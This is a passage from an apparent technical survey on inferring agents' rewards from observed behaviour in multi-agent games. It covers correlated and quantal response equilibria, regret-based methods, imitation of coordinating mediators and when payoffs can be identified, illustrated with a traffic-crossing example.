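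Suppose an observer doesn't know about the light and has only a separate count for each driver, showing that each stopped two thirds of the time. If the drivers chose independently, stopping would earn $\tfrac23\times4+\tfrac13\times1 = 3$ and going would earn $\tfrac23\times5 = 10/3$. Drivers who mix in a Nash equilibrium must be indifferent between their actions, so an observer who assumes one would reject the true payoffs. If the observer knew every payoff except the one for both going, they would infer that it is −1, when it is 0.

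Recording the two drivers' actions together would show the mistake, since independent drivers would both go in one meeting out of nine and these two never do. An observer who has the joint record and assumes only a correlated equilibrium can infer from the red-light inequality that the payoff when both go is at most 0. This bound is correct, unlike the exact value inferred under the Nash assumption, but it can't distinguish a payoff of −1 from one of −1,000.

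Bergerson also argues that a correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, because linear programming finds one in polynomial time. This helps an observer predict behaviour from known rewards. It matters less for inferring rewards, because once the observer knows the agents' policies, both equilibrium assumptions are linear inequalities in the rewards. If the agents choose independently, the two sets of inequalities are equivalent, so the assumptions can allow different rewards only when the agents' behaviour is correlated.

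### Predicting behaviour without settling on a reward

Real agents are rarely in an exact equilibrium of either kind. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, assume only that agents prefer joint behaviour with less regret, whether or not they achieve it. Payoffs are weighted sums of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights $w$. For a set $\Phi$ of deviations, such as "go whenever the light is red", the regret of a joint behaviour $\sigma$ is the largest average gain from any of them:

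$$\mathrm{Regret}(\sigma\,|\,w) = \max_{f\in\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}\sim\sigma}\big[u_f(f(\mathbf{a})\,|\,w) - u_f(\mathbf{a}\,|\,w)\big],$$

where $u_f$ is the payoff of the agent who deviates. The observer then looks for a prediction $\hat\sigma$ that has no more regret than the observed behaviour under every possible $w$. The true weights are among these, so the guarantee holds without the observer knowing them. If the demonstrators were within $\varepsilon$ of a correlated equilibrium and $\Phi$ contains every deviation, the prediction is within $\varepsilon$ of one too.

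Waugh and colleagues reduce this condition on infinitely many weights to a finite list of linear constraints. For each deviation, its average changes to the features under the prediction must equal a weighted average of the changes that the deviations produce under the observed behaviour. Many distributions usually satisfy these constraints, and the method picks the one with the greatest entropy, which is the safest choice for limiting the worst-case prediction error.

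At the crossing, very different behavior can have equally low regret. Suppose the only feature is the true payoff, so that the observer knows the payoffs except for their scale and sign. The drivers at the traffic light have no regret under the true payoffs, but neither do drivers who produce each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time. The method predicts this second distribution because it has the most entropy. It therefore predicts that both drivers go in a quarter of meetings, although the recorded drivers never did. Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that low regret does not determine how well off the players are, and they suggest also requiring the prediction to preserve each player's average features. In this example, each driver's average payoff would have to be 10/3, and only the original distribution achieves this without adding regret.

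The fitted prediction has the form

$$\hat\sigma(\mathbf{a}) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{f\in\Phi} r_f(\mathbf{a}\,|\,\theta_f)\Big),$$

where $r_f(\mathbf{a}\,|\,\theta_f)$ is the gain from deviation $f$ when the joint action is $\mathbf{a}$ and the weights are $\theta_f$. Each deviation has its own weights. One can interpret any of them as a description of what the agents want, but nothing makes them agree with one another. In the abstract of the first version, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) promised to recover a reward function as well as predict behaviour, and the later abstract promises only prediction. That is enough for a city that wants to forecast traffic, but a planner who needs to know what the drivers want would still have to choose a reward.

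The method needs little data because it estimates only the average effects of deviations. In a simulated rush hour, seven drivers each chose from four routes, which gives 16,384 joint outcomes but only 84 ways for one driver to switch from one route to another. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred was more accurate only after about 10,000 observations.

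Waugh and colleagues then changed the game and predicted the new behaviour from the old data. The table gives the log loss, which is lower when a method assigns more probability to what happens. A perfect prediction would score about 2.7.

| Change to the rush-hour game | Logistic regression | Regret-based method |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| An extra driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.50 | 3.14 |
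| Roadworks on the main road | 3.35 | 2.97 |

The simulated drivers were in a correlated equilibrium chosen to maximise their total welfare. The method had no access to this information, so its success here did not depend on a perfectly matched model.

Two other tests used real decisions. In the first, students in groups of four repeatedly decided whether to enter a market, and the payoff for entering fell as more of them entered. When both methods used only the expected payoffs, the regret-based method predicted the students' choices better than logistic regression at every sample size. Adding summaries of earlier rounds narrowed the gap, and logistic regression then did better with little data. Some of the apparent strategic behaviour was therefore just a response to recent results.

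The second data set covered six hotel chains in 40 Texas counties, where each chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing in each quarter. Compared with predicting from outcome frequencies alone, the regret-based method reduced log loss by 6.3%, separate single-agent inference by 4.3% and logistic regression by 2.6%. All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so the regret-based method's advantage came from predicting which one. The gains are modest, but they come from modelling the competition between chains.

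### Five solution concepts for two players

In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) do infer a specific reward for each player. They assume that the observer knows both players' policies in every state and which solution concept the players follow. They develop a separate method for each of five solution concepts, and these concepts lead to quite different behaviour at the crossing.

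| Solution concept | What the players do | Behaviour at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian cooperative strategy | Maximise their total payoff, even at their own expense | Both stop (total 8) |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | Follow the correlated equilibrium with the highest total | The traffic light above (total 6.67) |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | Follow the Nash equilibrium with the highest total | Either driver goes alone (total 6) |
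| Adversarial equilibrium | Follow a Nash equilibrium in which neither is hurt if the other deviates | None exists |
| Coordination equilibrium | Follow a Nash equilibrium that gives each player their highest possible payoff | None exists |

For the cooperative, adversarial and coordination versions, Lin and colleagues derive linear constraints that a pair of rewards must satisfy, then choose the most probable pair under a prior belief about the rewards. They consider this possible because the solution in each version is unique when it exists.

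The other two versions need a different way to choose a reward. Many rewards make the observed behaviour an equilibrium of the right type without making it the best one. Lin and colleagues use a linear programme that favours rewards under which the players' total value is high and cooperating fully for a single step would gain them little. They prove that within one game, the best correlated equilibrium has the smallest distance from full cooperation after such a step. But the programme compares different rewards for the same behaviour, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the observed behaviour is the best equilibrium under the reward it selects.

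They also say that the utilitarian Nash equilibrium is unique in every game. The crossing is a counterexample, since the two equilibria in which one driver goes alone have the same total utility. An observer who relies on uniqueness would have to know which driver has priority.

Lin and colleagues tested four of the methods on the two small grid games that Bergerson cited when comparing the Nash and correlated equilibria. In both games, two players head for their goals and bounce back if they try to enter the same cell. Each method received behaviour generated from the solution concept it assumes. The table gives the errors in the inferred rewards for the first game, on a scale where the true rewards run from 0 to 1. "Separate Nash inference" is an earlier method that assumes a Nash equilibrium and infers each player's reward separately.

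| How the players behaved | Matching method | Separate Nash inference | Single-agent inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 | 0.089 | 0.287 |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.104 | 0.271 |
| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015 | 0.104 | 0.061 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.085 | 0.409 |

In the second game, the correlated version's error fell to about $10^{-10}$ and the Nash version's was again zero. Each method was tested only on behaviour from its own solution concept, so these errors measure how well it can invert its own model, not how well the two assumptions describe behaviour. The data also contained no noise, so the results don't show which assumption tolerates mistakes better. In any state where each player always chooses a single action, the two assumptions impose equivalent inequalities, so exchanging the data would distinguish the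 assumptions only in states where the players' choices were random and correlated.

The separate Nash method had an error of 0.104 on behaviour that was a Nash equilibrium, so the correct solution concept did not by itself produce the near-perfect results. Lin and colleagues credit those results to the lack of noise, the exact equilibria observed, the observer's strong prior information and the tuning of the method's settings. The separate Nash method was given the same exact, noise-free behaviour, so the prior information and the tuning probably account for much of the difference between the two methods.

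Lin and colleagues tested the effect of the prior more directly in a simplified soccer game. They used the adversarial version to infer a player's reward, trained an agent on the inferred reward, and had that agent play one trained on the true reward. In one setting, the agent won 25.3% of games and lost 24.8% with the most informative prior, which favoured shooting from directly in front of the goal. With the least informative prior, it won none and lost 32.4%.

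The closest they came to testing noise was to hide the players' behaviour in some of the first grid game's 72 states and replace it with random moves. Hiding one state raised the Nash version's error from 0 to 0.052. With ten hidden, the error was 0.116, slightly higher than the separate Nash method's error with complete data. They did not run this test on the correlated version.

### Agents who are still learning

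Advertisers who bid for space next to search results may never reach an equilibrium, since their rivals and the popularity of search terms keep changing. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that each advertiser learns well enough to have little regret. This means that the advertiser's average profit over the whole period must come within $\varepsilon$ of what the best fixed bid would have earned against the same rivals. This assumption is weaker than a correlated equilibrium, in which an agent also cannot gain by changing its action only when it receives a particular recommendation.

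An advertiser's profit is its value per click, $v$, times its clicks, minus its payments. The observer knows the auction rules and everyone's bids, so it can calculate how any fixed bid $b$ would have changed the advertiser's average clicks, $\Delta P(b)$, and payments, $\Delta C(b)$. The low-regret assumption then becomes

$$v\,\Delta P(b) \;\le\; \Delta C(b) + \varepsilon \quad\text{for every fixed bid } b.$$

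For example, an advertiser gets 10 clicks a day for 10 dollars. A higher fixed bid would have brought 14 clicks for 18 dollars. The four extra clicks would have cost 8 dollars, so an advertiser with no regret values a click at no more than 2 dollars. A lower fixed bid would have brought 5 clicks for 3 dollars. That would have saved 7 dollars but lost five clicks, so a click must be worth at least 1.40 dollars. If the advertiser's regret may be up to 2 dollars a day, the range widens to between 1 and 2.50 dollars.

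Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs $(v,\varepsilon)$ that satisfy the inequalities the rationalizable set. It plays the same role as the feasible reward sets of earlier sections, with regret in place of the suboptimality gap, and the same question arises of how much error to allow. They prove that the set is convex for these auctions, which makes it easy to compute, and that estimating it takes only slightly more data than estimating values under a Nash equilibrium. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) adds that the set's shape depends on how the advertiser learns, so the shape can also help identify the learning algorithm.

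Nekipelov and colleagues used data from Microsoft's ad auctions to estimate that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their value. Some listings had almost no regret, but most had errors well above zero, which the researchers attributed to advertisers still learning. Microsoft did not know the advertisers' true values, so the estimates could not be checked against them.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) assigned values to the players, so they could check their estimates against the true values. They had 120 people bid in simulated ad auctions, in groups of five, with one auction per second for 25 minutes. The players never settled into an equilibrium and changed their bids more often as time went on. Nisan and Noti estimated each player's value as the one that would give that player the least regret. These estimates were at least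 as accurate as those from standard equilibrium methods, even under a payment rule that made bidding one's true value the best strategy whatever the others did.

However, low regret was a good assumption for only some players. In the second half of the session, those with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest lost more than 50%. Nisan and Noti had assigned the values at random, so the players' ability can't explain the difference. They suggest that players with low values kept overbidding because bidding sensibly meant coming last. All of the estimation methods made large errors for these players. High regret may therefore reflect frustration as well as inexperience, and it will not always disappear with practice.

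An observer who knows exactly how the agents learn can infer more. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) reconstructs an unknown payoff rule from the actions of agents who are still adapting to it. It assumes that each agent keeps a running score for every action and updates all the scores after each round with the payoffs those actions would have earned against the others' actual choices. The agent then favours actions with higher scores according to the Boltzmann rule. The observer trains a neural network that represents the payoff rule to maximise the probability of the recorded sequence of actions. Agents try many joint actions before they settle down, so their early play contains information that a record of the final equilibrium lacks.

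An and Du prove that an observer can use such data to infer the differences between an agent's payoffs for its own actions, given what the others do, if the Boltzmann rule is correct and $\beta$ is known. At the crossing, the observer would learn that going is better than stopping by 1 if the other driver stops, and worse by 1 if the other goes, but not whether a driver likes the other one to stop. Subtracting 10 from both of driver 1's payoffs when driver 2 stops would not change driver 1's choices, but driver 1 would now want driver 2 to go. The inequalities for Nash and correlated equilibria don't identify this preference either, which matters to anyone who wants to use the inferred payoffs to design a better traffic light.

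In simulations, the method recovered payoff differences well, even with 300 agents. When An and Du gave the observer the wrong learning parameters, such as the wrong $\beta$, it inferred payoffs less accurately and, in every setting, poorly predicted how the agents would behave with different learning habits. The rationalizable set avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on any particular learning rule, but it usually gives a range of values instead of a single estimate.

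### Matching the demonstrator's value can leave large regret

A learner can also copy coordinated behaviour without inferring any payoffs. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, consider a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns from an earlier mediator's recommendations how to coordinate a group of agents. They compare two measures of success. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be agent $i$'s expected return if everyone obeys mediator $\sigma$, and $J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)$ its return if it alone deviates in the way described by $\phi_i$. With $\sigma_E$ for the demonstrating mediator,

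$$\text{value gap} = \max_i\,\big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big], \qquad \text{regret gap} = \mathcal{R}(\sigma) - \mathcal{R}(\sigma_E),$$

where $\mathcal{R}(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i}\,[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i) - J_i(\sigma)]$ is the most that any agent could gain by disobeying. The value gap is the right measure if agents always obey. If they might not, the regret gap matters, for much the same reason as the Nash imitation gap in the previous section.

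Tang and colleagues prove that a learner can match the demonstrator's behaviour exactly in every state the demonstrator visits, which makes the value gap zero under any reward, and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the game. The regret gap comes from states that agents reach only after one of them disobeys.

Suppose a traffic light with a camera lets two drivers take turns, so each earns 3 a day on average. If driver 1 ever runs a red light, the light gives driver 1 red every day from then on, which is worth only 1 a day. Driver 1 therefore never runs a red light, and the recordings never show the punishment. A copy of the light could respond to a violation in any way, including by giving driver 1 a permanent green light worth 5 a day. As long as both drivers obey, this copy is indistinguishable from the original. But under the copy, driver 1 could run a red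 light once, lose 1 in the collision, and then earn 2 a day more than by obeying, for a net gain of 199 over the next 100 days.

More recordings of obedient drivers would not help. Inferring a reward and training the mediator on it until its average behaviour matches the recordings would not help either, although this does help a single-agent learner recover from its own mistakes. The difficulty doesn't arise in the one-shot games that Waugh and colleagues studied, because those games have no later states for a deviation to lead to.

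A small regret gap guarantees stability. If the demonstrator's recommendations are within $\delta_1$ of a correlated equilibrium and the regret gap is at most $\delta_2$, the learner's recommendations are within $\delta_1+\delta_2$ of one. But a small regret gap does not guarantee that everyone is as well off as under the demonstrator's recommendations. For example, neither driver has a reason to disobey a light that lets them take turns or one that always lets driver 1 go first, but driver 2 earns 3 a day under the first light and only 1 under the second. Tang and colleagues show that a zero regret gap ensures equal value only if it holds under every possible reward and for every possible deviation.

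They propose two algorithms for keeping the regret gap small. MALICE requires demonstrations that visit every state at least occasionally, and gives more weight to the states that deviations would make common. Ordinary imitation also bounds the gap under this condition, but its bound is inversely proportional to how often the demonstrator visits the rarest state. If that state makes up 0.1% of the demonstrations, the bound is 1,000 times larger than MALICE's for the same training error. BLADES doesn't need this coverage, but it requires asking the demonstrator what it would recommend in the states that follow each deviation. For the traffic light, this means asking the engineers what happens after a driver runs a red light.

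Both guarantees also assume that the demonstrator could repair the damage from any single deviation. Both algorithms consider every deviation in every round of training. With 10 states and 2 actions, an agent has more than a million possible deviations, since it can respond differently to each recommendation in each state. Tang and colleagues left practical versions to future work.

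## Assuming noisy responses: quantal response equilibrium

In a Nash or correlated equilibrium, no agent chooses an action that it expects to be worse than another. People do so all the time. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined an equilibrium that allows for this. Each agent chooses noisily, favours actions with higher expected payoffs, and correctly anticipates how the others choose, including their mistakes. In the usual version, the noise takes the Boltzmann form. If $u_i(a,\pi_{-i})$ is agent $i$'s expected payoff from action $a$ when the others follow $\pi_{-i}$, then every agent and action must satisfy

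$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,u_i(a,\pi_{-i}))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,u_i(a',\pi_{-i}))}.$$

These are fixed-point equations because each agent's probabilities depend on the others'. As $\beta$ grows, the solutions approach Nash equilibria. Agents also behave this way if each maximises its expected payoff plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy of its own choices, so many papers call these games entropy-regularised.

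### From frequencies to payoffs

Suppose that two players each choose between two actions, and the column player pays the row player the amount in the table.

| | Column player: first action | Column player: second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: first action** | $\theta_1$ | 0 |
| **Row player: second action** | 0 | $\theta_2$ |

Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the probabilities that the row and column players choose their first actions. With $\beta = 1$, dividing each player's two probabilities and taking logarithms gives

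$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \theta_1\nu - \theta_2(1-\nu), \qquad \log\frac{\nu}{1-\nu} = -\theta_1\mu + \theta_2(1-\mu).$$

Someone who knows the payoffs and wants to predict behaviour has to solve these equations for $\mu$ and $\nu$, which requires numerical search. The observer has the easier task. The frequencies are already known, so the equations are linear in the payoffs. If the row player chooses the first action 52.2% of the time and the column player 36.2%, they become

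$$0.362\,\theta_1 - 0.638\,\theta_2 = 0.088, \qquad 0.522\,\theta_1 - 0.478\,\theta_2 = 0.567,$$

and the solution is $\theta_1 \approx 2$ and $\theta_2 \approx 1$.

An observer who assumes a Nash equilibrium would put zeros on the right-hand sides, because players who mix in a Nash equilibrium must be indifferent between their actions. The first equation then gives $\theta_1 = 1.76\,\theta_2$ and the second gives $\theta_1 = 0.92\,\theta_2$, so both hold only if the payoffs are zero. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) points out that zero payoffs are compatible with any Nash equilibrium. Under a quantal response equilibrium, these data rule out zero payoffs, which would make both players choose each action half of the time.

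### When the equations have one solution

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, extend this calculation to any two-player zero-sum game whose payoffs are linear in known features, $Q(a,b) = \phi(a,b)^\top\theta$, with $d$ unknown weights. They compare the frequency of each action with that of the player's first action. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, this gives $m+n-2$ equations:

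$$X\,\theta = y.$$

Each row of $X$ contains the difference in features between an action and the player's first action, averaged over the opponent's play. The vector $y$ contains the log-ratios divided by $\beta$, with the sign reversed for the column player. The weights are unique exactly when $X$ has rank $d$. This requires $d$ to be at most $m+n-2$, so a game with ten actions per player provides 18 equations for 100 payoffs. The observer therefore needs to know much about the form of the payoffs in advance.

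In the two-action game, the rank condition fails when $\mu = \nu$, which happens only if $\theta_1 = \theta_2$. Both players then choose each action half the time, whatever the common payoff is, so the observer can infer that the two payoffs are equal but not how large they are.

Real observers have to estimate the frequencies. Liao and colleagues count how often each player chooses each action, then fit the weights by least squares. The squared error in the inferred payoffs falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, but small errors in the estimated frequencies can still distort the payoffs. After 1,000 rounds of the two-action game, the typical sampling error in the row player's frequency is 1.6 percentage points. An observer who counted 53.8% instead of 52.2% would infer payoffs of 1.65 and 0.70 instead of 2 and 1.

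When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues replace the single estimate with a confidence set. It contains all weights that satisfy the estimated equations to within a chosen tolerance and do not exceed a size limit. For two equal payoffs, this would be a narrow band around the line $\theta_1 = \theta_2$. With a suitable tolerance, the confidence set contains the whole feasible set with high probability and shrinks towards it as the amount of data grows.

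They tested both cases in simulations with between 1,000 and a million rounds. In a game where one player had four actions, the other had six, and two weights were unknown, the inferred payoffs approached the true ones at the predicted rate. In a game with six actions each and six weights, the rank condition failed and the inferred payoffs did not converge to the true ones, although the behaviour they predicted did converge to the true behaviour.

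In a Markov game, Q-values take the place of payoffs. Liao and colleagues work backwards from the last step. They infer the Q-values from the action frequencies in each state, compute the value of each state, and subtract the expected value of the next state from each Q-value to get the reward. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state changes nobody's choices, so without further assumptions the potential shaping of the first section would reappear. Liao and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the Q-values are linear in known features. The rank condition can hold only if no combination of those features adds the same number to every Q-value in a state. Cao and colleagues used a second environment for the same purpose.

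The table shows their results for a simulated game with four states, five actions per player and six steps.

| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in predicted choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

At the theoretical rate, ten times as much data should reduce an error by 68%. The error in predicted behaviour fell by 66%, but the error in the rewards fell by only 41%. Liao and colleagues say the results confirm that their method is consistent, which is true for predicted behaviour but much less clear for the rewards.

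### Why mistakes are informative

The players' mistakes are informative, like the commuter's detours, because how often they choose each action shows how far it falls short of the best one. Wu, Fang and colleagues call this the blessing of bounded rationality in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022). In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it, as shoppers respond to a shop's prices. In their example, the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

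| | Follower: action 1 | Follower: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: action 1** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Leader: action 2** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfectly rational follower always chooses action 2, so the leader should also choose action 2 and earn 1.1. Wu and colleagues cite experiments that estimate $\beta$ at 7.6 for people when payoffs run from 0 to 1. A follower with this value would choose action 1 about 32% of the time. The leader would then lose 31 on average by choosing action 2 and gain 32 by choosing action 1. To predict this, the leader has to know that action 1 is only slightly worse than action 2 for the follower, which it could never learn from watching a rational follower.

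Wu and colleagues prove that a leader with $m$ actions can recover the follower's payoffs from the exact response frequencies to $m$ different strategies, however many actions the follower has. What remains unknown is a constant for each of the leader's actions, which doesn't affect the follower's choices. If the leader sees only individual responses, the number needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ with failure probability $\delta$ is of the order

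$$\frac{m\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of follower actions and $\rho$ is the probability of the follower's rarest response. Earlier methods for perfectly rational followers could need a number that grows exponentially with the size of the game. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses the same model of the follower for games with continuous actions.

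But more noise helps only up to a point. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than another, and an observer who knows $\beta$ wants to estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.05. This takes about 900 choices at $\beta = 2.4$, which is close to ideal. It takes about 160,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, where the agent chooses almost at random, and about 88,000 at $\beta = 10$, where the agent makes a mistake only once in 22,000 choices. The simulations by Wu and colleagues fit this pattern. Their estimates improved slowly for very noisy followers and became unreliable again as followers approached perfect rationality, even when the leader searched for strategies that would draw out more varied responses.

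Freihaut and Ramponi find the same dependence on rare actions in general Markov games. Their bound on the number of samples for agents in a quantal response equilibrium is their bound for a pure Nash equilibrium divided by $\Delta_{\min}^4$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest action. If that probability is 10%, the bound is 10,000 times larger. This is only an upper limit, and the noisy data also contain more information about the rewards, but learning from near-rational agents could require a very large number of samples.

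### One opponent reveals only an average

Outside zero-sum games, each player has a separate reward function, and the equations determine less. For an agent with policy $\mu$ whose opponent follows $\nu$, Freihaut and Ramponi derive

$$\sum_b \nu(b|s)\,R(s,a,b) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\mu(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_b \nu(b|s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a,b)\,V(s').$$

This is Cao and colleagues' single-agent formula, except that the left-hand side is the reward averaged over the opponent's actions. The data don't determine how the reward varies across those actions.

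In the crossing example with $\beta = 1$, driver 1 gains 1 by going rather than stopping if driver 2 stops, and loses 1 if driver 2 goes. If driver 2 stops half of the time, these effects cancel and driver 1 goes in half of their meetings. From this, the observer can infer only that the two effects sum to zero, so effects of −5 and 5 would fit equally well. If driver 2 stops 90% of the time at weekends, driver 1 goes in 69% of those meetings. This gives a second equation, and solving the two together gives the correct effects of 1 and −1.

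Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work out how many different opponents' policies the observer needs. With $M$ states and payoffs that depend on the rivals' actions through $K$ independent features, including a constant, the number is

$$\left\lceil\frac{MK-1}{M-1}\right\rceil.$$

For two states and one rival with two actions, this requires three policies. If the payoffs can take any form, the observer also needs a second set of transition probabilities, because changes in the rival's behaviour cannot remove the ambiguity caused by reward shaping.

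The observer may still learn almost nothing when this requirement is met. If driver 2 stopped 51% of the time at weekends instead of 90%, driver 1 would go in 50.5% of meetings instead of 50%. The equations would still have a unique solution, but detecting the change would take tens of thousands of meetings. Liu and Lin prove that if the rivals' policies are ten times closer together, the observer needs about 100 times as much data to measure an effect that depends on one rival, and about 10,000 times as much for an effect that depends on two rivals jointly.

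Data on American Airlines and Southwest, comprising 2,204 quarterly records from 241 routes, illustrate the problem. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the records, so there is little evidence of how American behaves when Southwest is absent. The most precisely estimated effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had an uncertainty interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour spanned 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to that span would take about 35 times as much information.

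Freihaut and Ramponi also identify the full reward by assuming that it splits into one part that depends on the agent's own action and another that depends on the opponent's. Data from two suitable environments can then determine the reward up to a constant. The restriction is severe because, in a one-shot game with such rewards, an agent's best action never depends on what the other does. This excludes both the crossing and the stag hunt. In a longer game, agents can still affect each other through the states they reach.

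### Whether the equilibrium is unique

Freihaut and Ramponi rely on entropy regularisation to give a single equilibrium. It does so in zero-sum games at any finite $\beta$, because the entropy terms give each player exactly one best reply and the combined problem exactly one solution. In general-sum games, there can be more than one equilibrium when noise is low, as in their own stag hunt. Two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and nothing if they hunt different animals. If both have the same $\beta$, the equilibria are as follows.

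| $\beta$ | Chance that each hunter chooses stag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 2.8%, 13% or more than 99.9% |

The extra solutions appear once $\beta$ exceeds about 3.6. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that, in almost all games, quantal response equilibrium selects a single Nash equilibrium as noise disappears. Starting from random choice and gradually increasing $\beta$ leads these hunters to stag. But this is a rule for choosing among equilibria, and hunters with $\beta = 4$ who have settled on hare are also in equilibrium.

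Multiple equilibria are less of a problem for the observer here than under the Nash assumption, because the log-ratio equations hold in all of them. In an example from Freihaut and Ramponi, two hunters with rationality parameters of 0.5 and 1 choose stag 78% and 89% of the time, respectively. If the observer knows these parameters and that the game is symmetric, they can calculate that stag is better by about 3 when the other hunter chooses stag, and that hare is better by about 1 when the other chooses hare. This rules out both of the misleading games that fitted the Nash equilibrium, but the observer still cannot tell how much a hunter benefits from the other's choice. The calculation also depends on the hunters having different parameters, since two identical hunters would provide the same equation twice. In Freihaut and Ramponi's experiments on simple games, rewards inferred from quantal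 response equilibria created no new pure equilibria and correlated more closely with the true rewards than those inferred from Nash equilibria.

An observer who pools data from groups in different equilibria can infer the wrong payoffs. Suppose that $\beta$ is 4, half of the pairs of hunters almost always choose stag, and the other half choose it 2.8% of the time. On average, the hunters choose stag 51% of the time. An observer who treats this as one equilibrium, and already knows the other payoffs, would infer that catching a stag is worth 0.97 instead of 3. To predict what the hunters will do after the payoffs change, the observer must also guess which equilibrium they will reach. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes an estimation method that allows for several equilibria and demonstrates it on an asymmetric game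 of chicken.

### When the rationality parameter is unknown

Liao and colleagues assume that the observer knows $\beta$. As with the commuter, an observer who doesn't know $\beta$ can't determine the scale of the payoffs. The players in the two-action game could have $\beta = 1$ and payoffs of 2 and 1, or $\beta = 0.1$ and payoffs of 20 and 10. The difference matters if someone offers the row player a bonus of 1 for choosing the first action. The bonus would raise the frequency of that action from 52% to 68% in the first case, but only to 54% in the second.

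Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, resolve this by assuming that the observer knows the length of the vector $\theta$, which measures the overall size of the payoffs. They estimate the product $\beta\theta$ by least squares and divide its length by the known length of $\theta$ to get $\beta$. They prove that this determines both $\beta$ and $\theta$ if and only if the rank condition holds and at least one player does not choose uniformly at random.

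In simulated games with ten actions per player and 10,000 rounds, the true $\beta$ was 0.5 and the true $\theta$ had length 1.

| What the observer assumes | Error in $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| The length of $\theta$ is 1 | 0.124 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ (correct) | 0.140 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.503 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 1.045 |

Virk and colleagues stress that their method nearly matches an observer who knows $\beta$, but they gave the method an equally useful fact instead, the length of the weight vector. The large errors in the last two rows are almost exactly what halving or doubling a vector of length 1 would produce, so they reflect the wrong scale and not a failure to learn which features matter. When Virk and colleagues gave their method the wrong length, by a factor of up to ten in either direction, it still recovered the relative weights of the features accurately.

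Relative weights are enough for many purposes. Setting the length of $\theta$ to 1 by convention only chooses a unit, and the observer can still predict how the same players would behave if the features changed. To predict the effect of a bonus in dollars, the observer needs the true scale, which they could learn from the response to one bonus of known size. In Markov games, the method requires the length of the weights behind the Q-values, which is harder to know in advance because Q-values also include future rewards and the entropy terms.

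The method also assumes that both players have the same $\beta$. If the column player in the two-action game had $\beta = 2$ and the row player had $\beta = 1$, the observed frequencies would imply payoffs of 0.87 and 0.35. Their ratio is 2.45 instead of 2, and no normalisation would correct it. Larger games have spare equations that could reveal such a difference. *Homogeneity Bias* notes that most experimenters fit a single parameter to a pool of people, although their error rates probably differ. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found in 2000 that one shared parameter could not fit behaviour in asymmetric two-by-two games.

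### How much depends on the form of the noise

In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) model noise as a random error in how a player values each action. They proved that if the form of the noise is left open, quantal response equilibrium can explain any behaviour in any one-shot game, provided every action has some chance of being played. This holds even if the errors must be independent across actions, or must have the same distribution for every action. An observer who restricts the noise no further therefore cannot rule out any payoffs, the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann found with unknown planners.

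Requiring the errors to be independent and identically distributed restores some content, because a player must then choose the better of two actions more than half the time. In the two-action game, the row player chooses the first action 52.2% of the time, so it must be the better one. If both payoffs are positive, this implies that $\theta_1$ is more than 1.76 times $\theta_2$. The Nash observer got the same number but treated it as the exact ratio. Recovering the correct payoffs of 2 and 1 from this lower bound depends entirely on the Boltzmann formula and the value of $\beta$.

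A good fit in one game is therefore weak evidence that the formula is right. Haile and colleagues recommend testing it on several related games, with an explicit assumption about how the noise carries over between them. For example, a formula that fits the two-action game at $\beta = 1$ should also predict how both players respond when $\theta_1$ doubles.

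## Scaling noisy equilibria to large games and populations

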